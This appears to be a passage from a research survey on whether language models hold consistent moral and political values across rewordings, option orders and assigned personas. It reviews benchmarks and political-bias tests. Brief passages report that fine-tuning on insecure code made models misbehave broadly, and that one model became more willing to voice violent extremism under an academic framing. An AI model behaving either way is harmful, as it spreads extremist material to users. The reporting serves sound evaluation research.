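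In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore argues that because the models are so inconsistent on controversial topics, "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them", but this goes too far. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, someone can oppose euthanasia morally without opposing its legalisation, and would then look inconsistent across the topic. Their human participants were also less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights, and few would conclude that those people had no values concerning euthanasia.

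### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the models tested explain part of the disagreement between studies. Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, both weaker than most of the models that Moore and colleagues tested. Model size can't explain all of it, because Moore and colleagues, who found stable answers, and Khan and colleagues, who found unstable ones, both tested GPT-4o.

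Moore and colleagues reworded questions and recorded little more than support or opposition. Khan and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options on a four-point scale, where a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree" also counts as a change. A model can easily count as stable in the first study and unstable in the second.

The questions also differed. The Political Compass Test consists mostly of sweeping claims that a careful person might want to qualify. Moore and colleagues used plainer questions written by GPT-4, and 81 of the 180 distinct topics these covered were uncontroversial.

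Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory if even one of the ten wordings produced the opposite answer. If each wording had an independent 4.5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one opposite answer in ten would be $1-0.955^{10}$, or about 37%, which matches GPT-3.5's 23 contradictory propositions out of 62. The real contradictions were concentrated on certain propositions, so this isn't a model of what happened. But it shows that the same behaviour can look unstable when researchers count any contradiction and stable when they average over wordings. The widely separated coordinates are also the two most distant of ten results.

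### Opposed framings of one issue

A leading question is a different test, because it changes what the user asks for. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses about 115,000 pairs of prompts that a language model extracted from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why "you believe that sweatshops represent a net negative" for workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development.

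A second model gives each pair of replies a score $s$ from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). Two replies that both condemn sweatshops score 2, as do two that both defend them. If the model refuses one prompt, the pair scores 0, and if it refuses both, the pair scores 2. The final result is $25(\bar s+2)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score, so it runs from 0 to 100.

The Claude models did best, with scores of 68.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, 68.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 66.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. Qwen3-235B scored 42.9, or 57.4 in the version that reasons first. GPT-4o scored 24.6, GPT-5 scored 26.4 and GPT-5's chat version scored 19.5. A base model, which gave whatever explanation the prompt requested, scored 7.4.

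Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but judging by their own figures, refusals seem not to explain Claude's lead. Sonnet 4 refused both prompts in 2.4% of pairs and one prompt in 8.7%. Without those pairs, its average score is about 69, almost the same as with them. In 15% of pairs, Sonnet 4 answered both prompts by saying it lacked enough information. Even if each of those pairs scored 100, the rest would still average about 63.

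Whether a high score is good depends on what the request means. "Explain why you believe" could be a sincere question with a false premise, which an honest model should correct. It could also be an awkward way of asking for the strongest argument for a view. If so, a model that argues both sides is playing a role, as an actor does. GPT-5's low score shows that it goes along with the framing, but it might still give a steady answer to a neutral question about sweatshops.

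*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a later paper, also uses opposed pairs, but one of its measures, helpfulness consistency, appears to reward equal help for both sides. In its 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 76.3% on this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.8%, Grok 4.3 71.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 64.3%. Newer models didn't reliably score higher, as GPT-5 had scored 86.8% and GPT-5.2 only 50.8%. A model that argues both sides equally well would presumably score well on this measure and badly on VAL-Bench.

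### Repeating a question and rewording it

A model can answer the same prompt identically every time and still change its answer when the prompt changes slightly. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: GLM4, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and 1,613 scenarios that required a choice between two actions. Each model answered every item ten times.

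Mistral always gave the same answer when an identical questionnaire item was repeated, and it was just as consistent when each paraphrased version was repeated. Yet after small changes to the prompt, only 20.5% of its answers matched its original ones. Repeating the original questions alone would not have revealed this instability. GLM4, by contrast, changed its answer at least once in ten runs on every questionnaire item, but never changed its chosen action in the two-option scenarios. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options partly explains this difference.

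Llama 3 tended to choose whichever option came second. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the options, it kept only 36% of its original actions. The models' stated confidence barely correlated with how stable their answers were.

The PERSIST study, *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, extends this kind of testing to much larger models but measures personality traits, not values. The researchers gave two personality questionnaires to open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, with between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters. They shuffled the questions into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's open models only to test the effect of reasoning.

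Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues treat this as substantial instability and suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. But a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3, and that much variation is weak evidence for a claim about architecture.

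Their results on what causes the variation are more useful. Answers usually varied more when the model reasoned first, apparently because it produced different justifications on different runs. Shuffling the questions made a difference only when the model could still see its earlier answers. Keeping those answers visible made small models less consistent and the four largest models more consistent.

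### Models of 2026

Recent models are steadier when they have to make a concrete judgement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. One case is a choice between involuntary psychiatric detention and discharge. Each model answered every case ten times in free text, at a temperature of 1. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the cases, although 25 physicians disagreed sharply about many of them.

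How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed about a case. Chandak and colleagues also report that the recommendations changed in response to substantive changes in a case's value-relevant content. But the ten runs repeated the same case text, and Mistral's questionnaire answers show that a model can answer consistently when the text is repeated and still be sensitive to phrasing.

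*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also reports that models' moral verdicts are stable under rewording, but it tested only ten pairs of paraphrases. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 each gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that never changes its verdict from one that changes it a fifth of the time.

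The order of a list still has some effect. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, score 40 presidential actions from −5 to 5, twice a day for 30 days. Scores from two runs of the same prompt on one day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores from consecutive days, with the actions in a different order, differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Two runs of a Claude model on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad less than 1% of the time. A mid-month change to Mistral's service had a larger effect than reordering did, so a chatbot's default position can change without any change in the prompt.

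A model's overall score on a political questionnaire is less stable under rewording than its individual answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares official and paraphrased versions of a 62-item test in English, Spanish and French. Correlations between answers to the two versions ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, yet some models' positions on an axis changed substantially. Correlation ignores uniform shifts, so if a paraphrase raised a model's agreement with every item by the same small amount, the correlation would be perfect but the total could still change. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight open models in 14 languages, also finds that wording, language and answer format can all change a model's coordinates. It warns that removing randomness from the output can hide variation while making the model more sensitive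 to the prompt.

Even a stable answer may not reflect the value the question was meant to measure. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 48 real Swiss referendums to nine leading models in four languages. Consistency across languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4, but the models' answers to an abstract policy questionnaire didn't predict their votes. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. Such a model will keep most of its answers under any rewording, but its consistency reflects a reluctance to change the law more than a position on the issues.

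## How far an assigned political ideology moves the answers

Assigning a model an ideology is supposed to change its answers, unlike rewording the question. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) measured how large this change is in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* by giving seven open models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. Four of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Zephyr and the small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5), and three have at least 70 billion (Llama 3.3 and the large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5). Each model answered every proposition as 200,000 different characters, first from a plain description of the character and then with each of two political labels added, for a total of about 260 million answers.

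### Characters without an added label

The characters come from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic descriptions such as "a Brazilian parent who advocates for shows with strong female protagonists". Each prompt gave the model one description and one proposition to respond to from the character's perspective. The software allowed only tokens that could form part of one of the test's four answers, so no model could refuse or add a qualification. The temperature was zero, so the answers don't show how slightly a model may have favored one option over another.

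All seven models placed most of their characters in the left-libertarian quadrant. To measure how much of the compass a model could reach, Bernardelle and colleagues laid a grid over it and calculated

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{m}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of squares in the grid and $m$ is the number that contain at least one character. Coverage ran from 14% for the small Qwen to 49% for the large Llama 3.1. In both families with two sizes, the larger model covered more.

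A square counts towards coverage whether it holds one character or ten thousand, so a few outliers can raise the figure a lot. The characters' average distance from their common centre better reflects the usual spread. By that measure, the large Llama 3.1's characters were slightly less spread out than the small one's (1.45 points against 1.52, on axes from −10 to 10), although they covered 49% of the compass and the small one's only 35%. Most of the large model's characters were close together, but a minority were much further out. With Qwen2.5, both measures rose with size.

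The 200,000 PersonaHub personas don't represent any population, and no one knows where real people who fit these descriptions would score, so the left-libertarian cluster may not reflect the models' own politics. The test may also contribute to the cluster. Its first proposition is that globalisation "should primarily serve humanity rather than the interests of trans-national corporations", which few people of any party would want to deny.

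Other evidence makes a real lean more likely. The cluster reappeared when Bernardelle and colleagues used 20,000 American characters from a different collection. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had four small Llama and Qwen models write free-text answers on six topics. Every model leaned left on every topic, except for one Llama model on crime. However, their classifier had to label each answer left or right, so it couldn't record a balanced one.

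### Reordered options and reworded prompts

Bernardelle and colleagues repeated the unlabelled test on 20,000 characters with the four options in different orders, and then with three reworded prompts. They combined four measures of disturbance, such as how far the average position moved, into a stability score:

$$\text{stability}=\frac14\sum_{k}\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ stands for each measure in turn. A score of 1 means that nothing changed.

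Reordering generally affected larger models less. The large Llama 3.1 scored 0.93, and its average position moved by less than a tenth of a point, while Mistral's moved by 1.2 points. Larger models lost this advantage under rewording. The large Llama 3.1 fell to 0.68, below the smaller version's 0.73, and the two Qwen models both scored 0.80. The average positions of the three large models moved by 0.35 to 0.85 points.

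Some of this movement may have been reasonable, because the rewordings changed the task a little. One prompt asked for the model's opinion from the character's perspective. Another asked it to predict which position the character "would most likely take". A third asked it to play the character, opening with "You are" and the description. Yusuf might give one answer for himself while a well-informed observer would predict another, so a model that is sensitive to the difference would score lower on stability.

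### Adding a political label

For the next study, Bernardelle and colleagues put "a right leaning authoritarian" or "a left leaning libertarian" at the front of every description. A retired Olympic athlete became a right-leaning authoritarian retired Olympic athlete, with the rest of the description unchanged. The mean shift on one axis is

$$\Delta\mu=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(x_j^{\text{label}}-x_j^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

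where $x_j$ is the score of character $j$ and $n$ is the number of characters. This is close to the steerability $S$ defined earlier, except that the starting point is the same character without the label and not the model's default position. In the table of their results, a negative number is again a move to the left or towards libertarianism.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label, economic axis | Right-authoritarian label, social axis | Left-libertarian label, economic axis | Left-libertarian label, social axis |
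|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. It moved the three large models about 7 points on the social axis, more than a third of the axis. The left-libertarian label moved every model towards the libertarian end, but by much less, and it moved three of the small models to the right on economics. The small Qwen moved further right under the left-libertarian label (2.83 points) than under the right-authoritarian label (1.59).

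The word "libertarian" may explain why the three models moved right. In American usage it usually means someone who wants low taxes and free markets, and a small model could easily give that association more weight than "left leaning". If so, the models misinterpreted the framework, and the shift isn't evidence of any attachment to markets. Testing a label such as "left-wing anarchist" would help to check this, because it keeps the hostility to state power without the free-market association.

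### What the effect sizes and p-values mean

A shift of 2.83 points is hard to judge without knowing how much a model's characters differ anyway. Cohen's $d$ divides the shift by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d=\frac{\Delta\mu}{s},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{plain}}^2+s_{\text{label}}^2}{2}}$$

where the two terms under the root are the variances of the scores without and with the label. The small Qwen's shift of 2.83 gives a $d$ of 3.94, while the small Llama's much longer shift of 4.52 under the right-authoritarian label gives only 2.99. Qwen's characters all answered so similarly that a modest move carried nearly the whole group clear of its old position. A large $d$ can therefore reflect a model that barely distinguishes one character from another, and the shift in points is the better measure of how far the answers went.

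The p-values add almost nothing. Bernardelle and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the individual shifts by size and checks whether the ranks of the upward and downward shifts add up to similar totals. If all $n$ characters move the same way, the test statistic reaches its maximum of about

$$z_{\max}\approx\frac{\sqrt{3n}}{2}$$

With 200,000 characters, the test statistic can be at most 387.3, and several of the results equal that maximum. The smallest value in the study was 215. A value slightly above 4 would have been significant at the 0.1% level, even after correcting for all 28 comparisons, and an average shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation would have produced one. Bernardelle and colleagues therefore base their interpretation on the size and direction of the shifts.

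The study used 200,000 characters but only one phrase for each ideology, and its rewording checks covered only unlabelled characters. So it isn't known whether a synonym would have moved the answers equally far. This matters for the weaker effects, because rewording alone moved Mistral's average by 1.5 points on the social axis, more than the left-libertarian label did. It is much less of a concern for the 7-point shifts.

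### Occupations and interests

For the last study, Bernardelle and colleagues returned to the unlabelled answers, sorted the character descriptions by meaning into 15 themes, such as sport, software and farming, and compared the positions of each theme's characters with those of all the characters. Business characters were to the right of the average on economics, and characters connected with history were to the left. Characters in the political theme were unusually common at both the right-authoritarian and left-libertarian extremes.

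The differences came mostly from a few propositions about markets and regulation, plus some about authority and civil liberties, rather than from a uniform shift left or right across all the answers. History characters were more inclined than average to agree that land shouldn't be a commodity and that it is sad to see drinking water sold as a branded product, and business characters were less inclined to.

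Some descriptions state the politics outright ("A socialist historian from Oxford, England"), so the study can't isolate the effect of occupation. The shift may also be accurate, since people in different occupations do tend to vote differently, and a model that gave a factory owner and a labour historian identical opinions would portray at least one of them poorly. Bernardelle and colleagues are concerned about "silent ideological drift", in which a product with information about its users slants its answers without telling them. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because it told the model to answer as someone with a given occupation, whereas a café owner who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage hasn't asked it to answer as a café owner.

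### Why the right-authoritarian label moved answers further

One explanation is that the models had further to go. Suppose people who hold the two outlooks score $+T$ and $-T$ on an axis, an unlabelled model starts at $-b$, and it covers the same share of the distance whichever way it goes. The ratio of the two shifts is then

$$r=\frac{T+b}{T-b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{b}{T}=\frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

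For the large Qwen, $r$ is about 3 on both axes, which makes $b/T$ about one half. If firm adherents score 6 points from the centre, a starting point of −3 would account for the whole asymmetry. Llama 3.3 would need to start at about −4.2 on economics. Both starting points are plausible for a language model, since GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 and −4.4 with one of the wordings that Röttger and colleagues tried. The large models could therefore follow instructions to play either side equally well. This assumes that the two targets are equally far from the centre, which nobody has checked.

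Another possibility is that the models caricature the right. Many people call themselves libertarians but hardly anyone calls himself an authoritarian, so the models' training text probably uses "authoritarian" mainly as an accusation. A model assigned that label might then agree too readily with the test's proposition that society needs "people above to be obeyed and people below to be commanded". The believer in the earlier example gained steerability by caricaturing his neighbours, and some of the 7-point shifts could come from the same fault.

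The authoritarian label made the characters more varied in six of the seven models, whereas a single stock caricature should have made them more alike. In the large Llama 3.1, their average distance from the group's centre rose from 1.45 to 2.28, so the athlete and the young mother still answered differently as authoritarians. The left-libertarian label reduced this distance in every model, to 0.74 in the large Llama 3.1. That looks more like crowding at one end of the scale, as would be expected if the characters had little room left to move. The characters could still all be exaggerated despite their differences, and checking this would require scores from real people with these views.

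A third explanation appeals to uneven training data. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how predictable ten models found the texts of political parties, using datasets that cover 37 languages. Their measure was perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The texts of far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than those of social-democratic parties. Base models and the assistants made from them gave highly correlated results, which suggests that the difference comes from pretraining.

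Poor familiarity with right-wing texts doesn't obviously predict a *bigger* move to the right. It helps explain one only in combination with the caricature explanation, since a model trained on little of a movement's writing may portray it crudely. The unfamiliarity also isn't confined to the right. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compared machine translations of material from the European Parliament. Translations were best for the large centre-right, centre-left and liberal groups, and worst for the members outside any group and the left-wing NGL. Models seem less familiar with both edges than with the centre, which doesn't explain why they would move further toward one edge than the other. For the large models, room to move explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It can't explain why some small models moved the wrong way on economics, and a misunderstood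 label is a more plausible explanation for those.

### Newer models and their default positions

The seven models were released between October 2023 and January 2025. Bernardelle and colleagues chose extreme labels to find out how far the answers could move, so the results don't show what "mildly conservative" would do. They also don't show what the models would have written if they hadn't been limited to four options. Bernardelle and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on 100 characters with its reasoning switched off. Both labels moved its answers in the expected direction, and the right-authoritarian label moved them visibly further.

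Most tests of 2026 models have measured their default political position, with no ideology assigned. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, 2026) put political questions to the models behind the main chatbots and limited each answer to 30 words. According to AInauten's summary, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in over 90%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. The word limit leaves little room for both sides of an argument, although Gemini usually included both.

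The most surprising result concerns Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab. Gab promotes it as built on Christian values and conservative principles, but it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. This suggests that the large shifts in Bernardelle and colleagues' experiment depended on the prompt attaching the label directly to the character who was answering. A general commitment to conservative principles, however Gab instilled it, evidently didn't have the same effect on short answers to particular questions.

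"Left" in these results means left in American terms. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of six models before the Swedish election. The models wrote about 148,000 texts, covering 107 Swedish issues and 77 kinds of writing task. Most of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender. Grok also stood out in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, as the only one of seven chatbots whose answers to political quizzes had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. When the Swedish tasks explicitly asked for an argument for or against a proposal, the models largely complied.

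Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether a model serves both political sides equally well, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes matching requests from opposed perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. A Claude model judges whether the replies are comparable in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

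This tests whether a model can be steered equally well toward either side, at least in writing and arguing. It puts little weight on the model's default position, so a model with strong socialist leanings could get full marks if it wrote equally good essays for both parties. Anthropic works on the default separately, by rewarding replies that fit certain traits during training. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. If that training succeeds, the neutral default comes from the developer, much as Grok's deviations may have come from its developer.

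Anthropic also wants Claude to describe each side's views faithfully enough that the side would recognise them. Its evaluation is less suited to checking this, because the judges are language models too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise, but the models would also agree if they had all learned the same distorted picture of conservatives. Model graders can miss simpler failures as well. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked.

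Newer Claude models score higher still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 reached 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from funny stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user. Refusals of political prompts fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The card also reports a less welcome rise in steerability in tests on violent extremism, where Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise.

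These percentages are mostly about American politics, in English. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria to prompts in several languages and found that a model's neutrality changes with the language of the prompt.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tests something closer to ordinary use, where the user has a slant but hasn't assigned one to the model. It uses about 500 questions, with five on each topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies for faults such as covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions. They were less objective on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones.

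The asymmetry is the reverse of the one Bernardelle and colleagues found, but a single left-leaning default could produce both. A label is an instruction to leave the default position, and the right-authoritarian position is further away from it. When a charged question comes without such an instruction, a model probably agrees most readily with a user whose views are already close to its default.

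## Which moral values persist under different personas

Bernardelle and colleagues moved large models' answers by as much as 7 points on a 20-point axis by adding political labels to personas. Most personas have no political label. For example, a Protestant born in Romania who does semi-skilled work in Uruguay could hold almost any moral view. Researchers have used personas like this one to test which of a model's answers stay the same when the persona changes.

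### Questionnaires answered by random characters

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2026) had models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a 57-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire in character. They built each character by randomly choosing an age, sex, income, family situation, education, job, ethnic group, religion and country. Some of the combinations were unlikely, such as a high-earning farm manager who was born in Macao, lives in Italy and has only an early childhood education.

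Lee and colleagues tested seven models between April and June 2024: three Claude 3 models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model answered every item as 200 different personas, with one item per prompt and a forced choice among six options. They repeated this with two more sets of 200 personas.

Most characters gave the same answer to a given item, so the character did not largely determine the answers. On average, about 60% of the answers to an item fell on a single option. When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet played the characters, over 90% of the answers were "strongly agree" for the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do.

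To compare the moral foundations, Lee and colleagues measured how concentrated the answers were:

$$I(d)=1-\frac{H(p_d)}{\log_2 6},\qquad H(p_d)=-\sum_{k=1}^{6}p_d(k)\log_2 p_d(k)$$

where $p_d(k)$ is the share of answers on foundation $d$ that chose option $k$. The index is 1 if every answer is the same, 0.61 if the answers split evenly between two options, and 0 if they spread evenly over all six. Lee and colleagues call it an inertia index, but it differs from the inertia defined earlier because it ignores the default position. If every persona moved a model from 3 to 5, the index would still be 1. They therefore also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers with and without a persona, which is 0 if personas change nothing.

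| Foundation | Concentration | Change from the default | Share of answers on the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Care (avoiding harm) | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Sanctity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

In all seven models, answers varied less on care and fairness than on the other three values. Each model also rated care and fairness above its own average and the other three below it. On Schwartz's questionnaire, power scored lowest or second lowest in every model.

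The stripes are much better evidence that the bias lies in the models and not in the personas than the correlation Lee and colleagues cite. The average scores from the three sets of characters correlated at over 0.99, but this could happen even if the answers depended entirely on the character. If half the characters always answered 6 and the other half always answered 2, any large random set would average about 4, so the three sets would agree almost perfectly.

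Lee and colleagues' check on item order gives weaker evidence of stability than their reported correlation suggests. When they shuffled the items, the score for care fell from 0.60 above the average to 0.14 above it, and the score for fairness rose from 0.29 below the average to 0.04 above it. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the two versions, but the five foundation scores they list correlate at only about 0.49.

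Some answers depended on the character's religion. In three of the models, the average score for tradition was 2.48 for characters without a religion, 3.76 for Protestants and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism, the value in Schwartz's scheme closest to care and fairness. The character's sex had almost no effect on any of the scores. Lee and colleagues caution that the religious differences may partly reflect stereotypes.

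### Variation within and between characters

A model's answers can vary from one character to another, or between repeated runs of the same character. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measures these two kinds of variation separately. Fifteen models played 100 characters from PersonaHub, the collection that Bernardelle and colleagues used, and rated the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 0 to 5. Each model answered each item ten times per character, at a temperature of 0.1.

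Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average of the ratings that character $p$ gives to question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation. *Moral robustness* is

$$R=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma},\qquad \bar\sigma=\frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

where $|P|$ and $|Q|$ are the numbers of characters and questions. It is high when a character's repeated answers agree. *Moral susceptibility* is

$$S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}$$

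where $\bar\mu_q$ is the average of $\mu_{pq}$ over all characters. It is high when different characters answer differently. If a model had only two characters, one who always answered 5 and one who always answered 1, its susceptibility would be 2 and its robustness infinite.

| Family | Models | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
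| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Models differed much more in robustness than in susceptibility. Robustness is the reciprocal of how much a model's ratings vary when the same question is repeated, and susceptibility is how much they vary between characters. The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 33 times as high as the least robust, while the most susceptible model scored only 1.6 times as high as the least susceptible. The two measures were almost uncorrelated. The 33-fold difference in robustness reflects a small difference in rating points. On a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeated ratings typically varied by 0.01 points and Grok 4's by 0.3. In every model, changing the character moved the answers more than repeating the question did.

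These newer models show the same pattern across moral foundations as those Lee and colleagues tested. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility was lower for fairness (0.55) and care (0.63) than for authority (0.86), loyalty (0.89) and sanctity (0.98).

Part of this difference probably comes from the rating scale. Without a persona, the models' average rating was 4.41 for fairness and 2.53 for loyalty. Ratings between 0 and 5 with an average of $m$ can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{m(5-m)}$, which is 1.6 for fairness and 2.5 for loyalty. The ratio of these limits is 0.64, close to the 0.62 ratio of the two susceptibilities. If the characters' averages are close to the default, the limited room at the top of the scale could account for most of the difference, but it wouldn't explain why the fairness ratings are so high.

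### Whether susceptibility comes from pretraining

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness, because robustness differs sharply between model families. They infer that pretraining mainly determines susceptibility, because companies pretrain on similar text and their models are similarly susceptible.

The comparison doesn't support either inference very well. Models in one family usually share much of their pretraining as well as their post-training, so a difference between families could come from either. A simpler explanation for the similar susceptibility is that all 15 models played the same 100 characters. Models that play those characters competently would show a similar spread, however they learned to do it.

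The statistics don't rule out an effect of model family on susceptibility. Family accounted for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness and 54% of the variance in susceptibility, though the second figure wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.137$). Sorting 15 models into six families at random would produce a figure of 5/14, or 36%, on average. The 54% is compatible with chance, but also with a moderate family effect that 15 models are too few to confirm.

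Experiments that change the training are more informative. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, took two GPT and two Qwen models that had finished pretraining and trained them further on code with security flaws, which is known to cause bad behaviour on unrelated topics too. Susceptibility rose by 37% to 112%. The average rise was 70%, which is more than the gap between the least and most susceptible of the original 15 models.

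The models had not become better at playing characters. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, and characters contradicted themselves more often. Two Qwen models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice became only 4% to 16% more susceptible. Later training can therefore change susceptibility, but these harmful datasets are a poor guide to how much ordinary post-training changes it.

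Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used standard post-training methods to train GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism. They then instructed the models to decide by the opposite principle. The models could follow either principle at first, but as training went on, those trained towards individualism increasingly gave the individualist answer whatever the instruction.

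In most of these failures, the models also couldn't identify which of the two answers was the collectivist one. Further training only on identifying the collectivist answer made the models much easier to steer again and mostly left their new default in place. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also finds, across three model families, that current post-training makes models harder to steer through the prompt.

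Pretraining probably provides most of a model's knowledge of how people differ, but later training clearly affects how much of that knowledge the model uses in its answers. To separate the two contributions, researchers would need to measure susceptibility in a base model and again after each stage of its post-training. All 15 models in the original comparison were assistants that had already completed post-training.

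### Blame in everyday disputes

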